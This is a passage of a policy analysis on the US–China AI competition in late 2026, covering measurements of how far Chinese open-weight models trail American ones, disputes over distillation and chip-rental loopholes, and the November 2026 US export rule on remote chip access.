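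Graylin argues that even superintelligence would give America only a temporary advantage, which might disappear within weeks or months unless Washington immediately used the untested system in an all-out attack on China. Such an attack, Graylin argues, would bring devastating retaliation. This assumes that China could still retaliate, which believers in a decisive advantage doubt. Graylin also cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in cybersecurity. But OpenAI is also American, so although the example shows that one company's lead can vanish quickly, it doesn't show that America lost its lead over China.

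Dan Wang reaches a similar conclusion from the state of Chinese AI, in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. He argues that Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow soon after an American breakthrough, so America would have no lasting monopoly unless the first superintelligence were decisive immediately. Rhodium Group expected China to have a model as capable as Mythos within months. Wang's argument would be weaker if the gap between American and Chinese models grew to the two years that Anthropic hopes for, because America would have far more time to use its advantage before China caught up.

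Rhodium Group has a different reason to doubt that America can lock in its lead. It thinks Washington pays too much attention to chips, cloud computing and models, where America is strong today. Over the 2030s, the raw materials, batteries, networks and robots that AI needs to operate in the physical world may matter more. China is strong in many of these and could withhold the magnets and minerals that American manufacturers need. Rhodium proposes a coalition of allies large enough to match China's market and production. It still wants America to compete, but it assumes the contest will last well beyond 2028.

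Wang, like Graylin, points to America's short-lived nuclear monopoly. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, replies that the comparison depends on the circumstances. Having the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second or third mattered much in the Cold War. By that reasoning, an American lead of a year or two would be most valuable if the United States and China were already at war.

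Triolo fears that pursuing such a lead could cause the war. He recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he was still concerned about a race, especially one between equally matched countries, and saw no conflict between that concern and his support for export controls. His position is consistent if the controls can create a clear lead. But if they leave China a few months behind and convinced that America is about to gain a decisive advantage, they could produce the close and dangerous race he wants to avoid.

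## Why Chinese models stayed months behind, and the restrictions of November 2026

Export controls could produce a clear American lead or a close race, depending on why Chinese models have kept up so far. In late 2026 the United States had seven to ten times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models were only months behind. Anthropic and its critics disagree about why, and new American restrictions in November began to test their explanations.

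Chinese models stayed only months behind partly because a compute gap causes a shorter delay when compute and methods are improving fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability also halves every eight months, as in the estimate that CNAS cites, a laboratory that keeps up with both trends increases its effective compute about sevenfold each year. At that pace, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would reach the rival's present level in about 14 months. At the ratio of 3.5 to 1 that Parrack estimates for the leading laboratories, it would take about eight months.

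This rough calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories add compute as fast as American ones and have equally good methods. They have probably added it more slowly, so eight months may be too low. Most measurements of the model gap are below eight months, which leaves a difference of at least a few months to explain.

### Measuring the model gap

Most measurements of the lag cover open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks for the first publicly sold closed model to score at least as high as a given open model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared,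 so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. Claude Fable 5.2 then led with 368.

The lag also depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that customers could use the model over the internet from 23 October, and counting from that day gives a lag of only 52 days. On another Artificial Analysis index, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher that day. Within six weeks, one could have put the same model 52, 64 or 93 days behind, or called it second in the world.

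The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a slightly smaller gap in July, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

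The US government contributed most directly through a joint evaluation with AISI, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests gives a model a known software flaw and measures how often the model can turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The difference is large, but the American models are unnamed and a percentage does not convert into months. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

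Public benchmarks tend to understate how far behind trailing models are, because developers can train for them, deliberately or not, and the answers may appear in training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. The open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

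| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | best open model and closed models on public sale, general tests | 3 months (2 at release) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | best open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | best open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | two Chinese open models and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
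| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| *Why America Wins*, forecast | leading Chinese and American models | 3–6 months |

Old tests can understate the gap between models. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a weaker model can match their scores without matching their ability. SemiAnalysis therefore divides its history of open models into eras and compares each era's models on the tests that mattered at the time. An index that combines many tests, such as the one behind Epoch AI's four-month average, also reduces the problem.

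None of these measurements directly tests AI 2027's forecast, which concerns the models laboratories have rather than those customers can buy. In the scenario, the leading companies use their best models internally before they sell anything comparable. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models. Claude Mythos, for example, was unavailable to the general public for months. Counting such models would add to the American lead.

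Chinese laboratories may also have models they have not made public. Anthropic wrote in May that they seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary instead of releasing them openly. If so, measuring only open models would understate what China can do. Leaving out hidden models on both sides partly cancels out, but American companies have more compute for models they do not sell, so the public figures probably understate the gap. The forecast of three to six months was roughly right for public models on general tests, but probably a little low when unreleased models are counted.

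### Anthropic's explanation

According to Anthropic, Chinese models have stayed close to American ones because of talented researchers, loopholes in the chip controls, and large-scale distillation of American models. It thinks the loopholes have given Chinese laboratories more compute than the controls were meant to allow.

Some of that compute comes from chips smuggled in violation of American law, and some from chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The controls on shipping hardware did not clearly cover such rentals. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

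The best evidence that rented chips matter comes from Moonshot. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The sources are anonymous, and a company has reason to exaggerate how much a rule would hurt it. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, the developer of the best open model depends on chips outside China for much of its speed.

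The evidence on distillation is broad but less conclusive. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to a company short of compute because it can pay for a difficult answer once and use it many times in training.

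These documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to the leading models. Several of the projects Reuters describes trained smaller models in particular skills. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

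A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a way to measure how much distillation contributed.

### The critics' explanation

Graylin and other critics give most of the credit to Chinese research, and say that nearly every laboratory distils. Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress supports parts of both explanations. He credited Chinese companies' work on efficiency but also stressed their lack of compute and capital. On his account, good research has reduced the effects of the shortage but not eliminated them.

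The speed of Moonshot's work is evidence for the critics. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 and scored slightly higher on one of the Artificial Analysis indexes. Moonshot could hardly have collected Fable 5.1's answers, trained on them and tested the result in that time unless its own model was already close. It could have distilled earlier American models, and there is no public evidence of how much it used any of them, but a company that only copied would probably lag by more than 52 days.

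Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's ranking, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind the closed models and about three months behind Kimi. Amazon designs its own AI chips and faces no export controls, so compute is evidently not enough by itself. The comparison is weaker because nobody knows how hard Amazon tried, or whether it followed rivals' terms of use, which forbid training on their models' outputs.

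Z.ai's latest model, GLM-5.4, may also support the critics' case. The company released it on 23 November, after American laboratories had tightened their safeguards against distillation. The model builds on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the design would be a substantial efficiency gain, like those DeepSeek made with V3 and V4.

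Anthropic and the critics both tend to neglect the leaks, published papers and researchers changing jobs that AI Futures Project used to explain the small gap. Neither chip rules nor safeguards on American models stop ideas from spreading in these ways. A laboratory that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments, which saves compute as well as time.

### The rule on chips abroad

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced a rule in mid-November to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting remote access to advanced chips. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Under the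 official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, although some news reports said it took effect as soon as it was announced.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers a data centre that acquires its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban all such rentals. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, are exempt.

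The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or a group of linked ones.

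That is small for AI training. DeepSeek's final run for V3 took just under two months on 2,048 chips that calculate as fast as an H100. It would have taken about five months on 760 of them. V4-Pro, which needed roughly three times the compute, would have taken about 15 months at the same efficiency. A Chinese company might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but that would work much better for serving customers than for training a large model.

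To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers unusually likely to be stops on the way to forbidden buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

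The effect on existing rentals will take longer to appear. Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. Enforcement will also be difficult, because companies such as ByteDance run large recommender systems as well as language models, and an inspector would need to establish which of them a given chip was running.

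### American laboratories' measures against distillation

No comparable public rule covers distillation, which is generally legal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competitors, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Both companies have introduced technical safeguards that make it harder to collect output on a large scale.

The safeguards seem to have had some effect before the chip rule did. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the release was delayed partly because safeguards had become more effective. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the person said the new limits on compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation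 crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies with stalled models.

This is the most specific evidence yet that distillation matters to a leading Chinese model. But it comes from one anonymous person, and large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons.

### What the two explanations predict

If Anthropic is right, the model gap should grow over the next year. By the calculation at the start of this section, it would grow by five or six months if Chinese laboratories kept improving their methods as fast as American ones but added no compute for a year, while American laboratories added it at the recent global rate. Starting from Raschka's three months, the gap would reach eight or nine months by late 2027. Losing access to distillation would widen it further, but new Huawei chips and approved rentals would narrow it.

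If the critics are right, the gap should stay roughly within its present range. Chinese laboratories would respond to the shortage by building more efficient models, as they did before, and by serving more of their customers with Huawei chips. New releases might become less frequent but should still come within a few months of the American ones.

A stable gap would not settle the argument, however, because officials might grant many licences, smugglers might find new routes, or ideas might continue to spread through papers and hiring. Differences between laboratories could be more informative than the overall gap. If rented chips matter most, Moonshot should slow down more than companies with large stocks of chips at home. If distillation matters most, Chinese models should lose ground even at laboratories with enough compute.

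Beijing's draft export controls could also distort the results. They might stop companies from publishing models with at least two trillion parameters, and GLM-5.5 is well above that size. If Z.ai finished the model but kept the weights private, measurements of open-weight models would show a growing gap for reasons unrelated to American policy. A better test would include Chinese models available only as an online service, use private questions, and date each model from the day customers first get access.

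The first two weeks under the rule are far too short to show its effect. A complete freeze on new Chinese compute, widening the gap by five or six months a year, would have added less than a week to it by 3 December. Raschka's measure grew by two weeks in that time only because nobody released a better open model. The models on sale in December had also finished most of their training before the rule existed, and the deadline for existing rentals had not arrived. Single American releases cause much larger jumps. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 about ten weeks later. That eight-point rise equals the average gap between open and closed models earlier in the year.

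### Chinese responses and the nine-month forecast

Chinese officials have defended distillation and objected to the chip rule. When American officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitments. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation, though Chinese government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

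On 17 November, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington imposed the new chip controls unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule appeared as President Trump was travelling to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

Data centre owners in Asia reacted quickly. The Business Times reported that some were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, though many things affect that price. If American laboratories take over the chips that Chinese companies give up, the rule will widen the compute gap by increasing American compute as well as reducing Chinese compute.

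By the end of November there were forecasts of a larger model gap. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, an analysis for Tom's Hardware, that the export controls and the distillation crackdown might push Chinese models up to nine months behind. Nine months is plausible for late 2027 and close to the gap that a year without new compute would produce on Raschka's measure. But Dan Wang had already put the American lead at six to nine months before the rule took effect, and open models have trailed by eight to ten months on private tests. A nine-month gap would therefore support Anthropic's explanation only if the same measure had shown a clearly smaller gap before November 2026.
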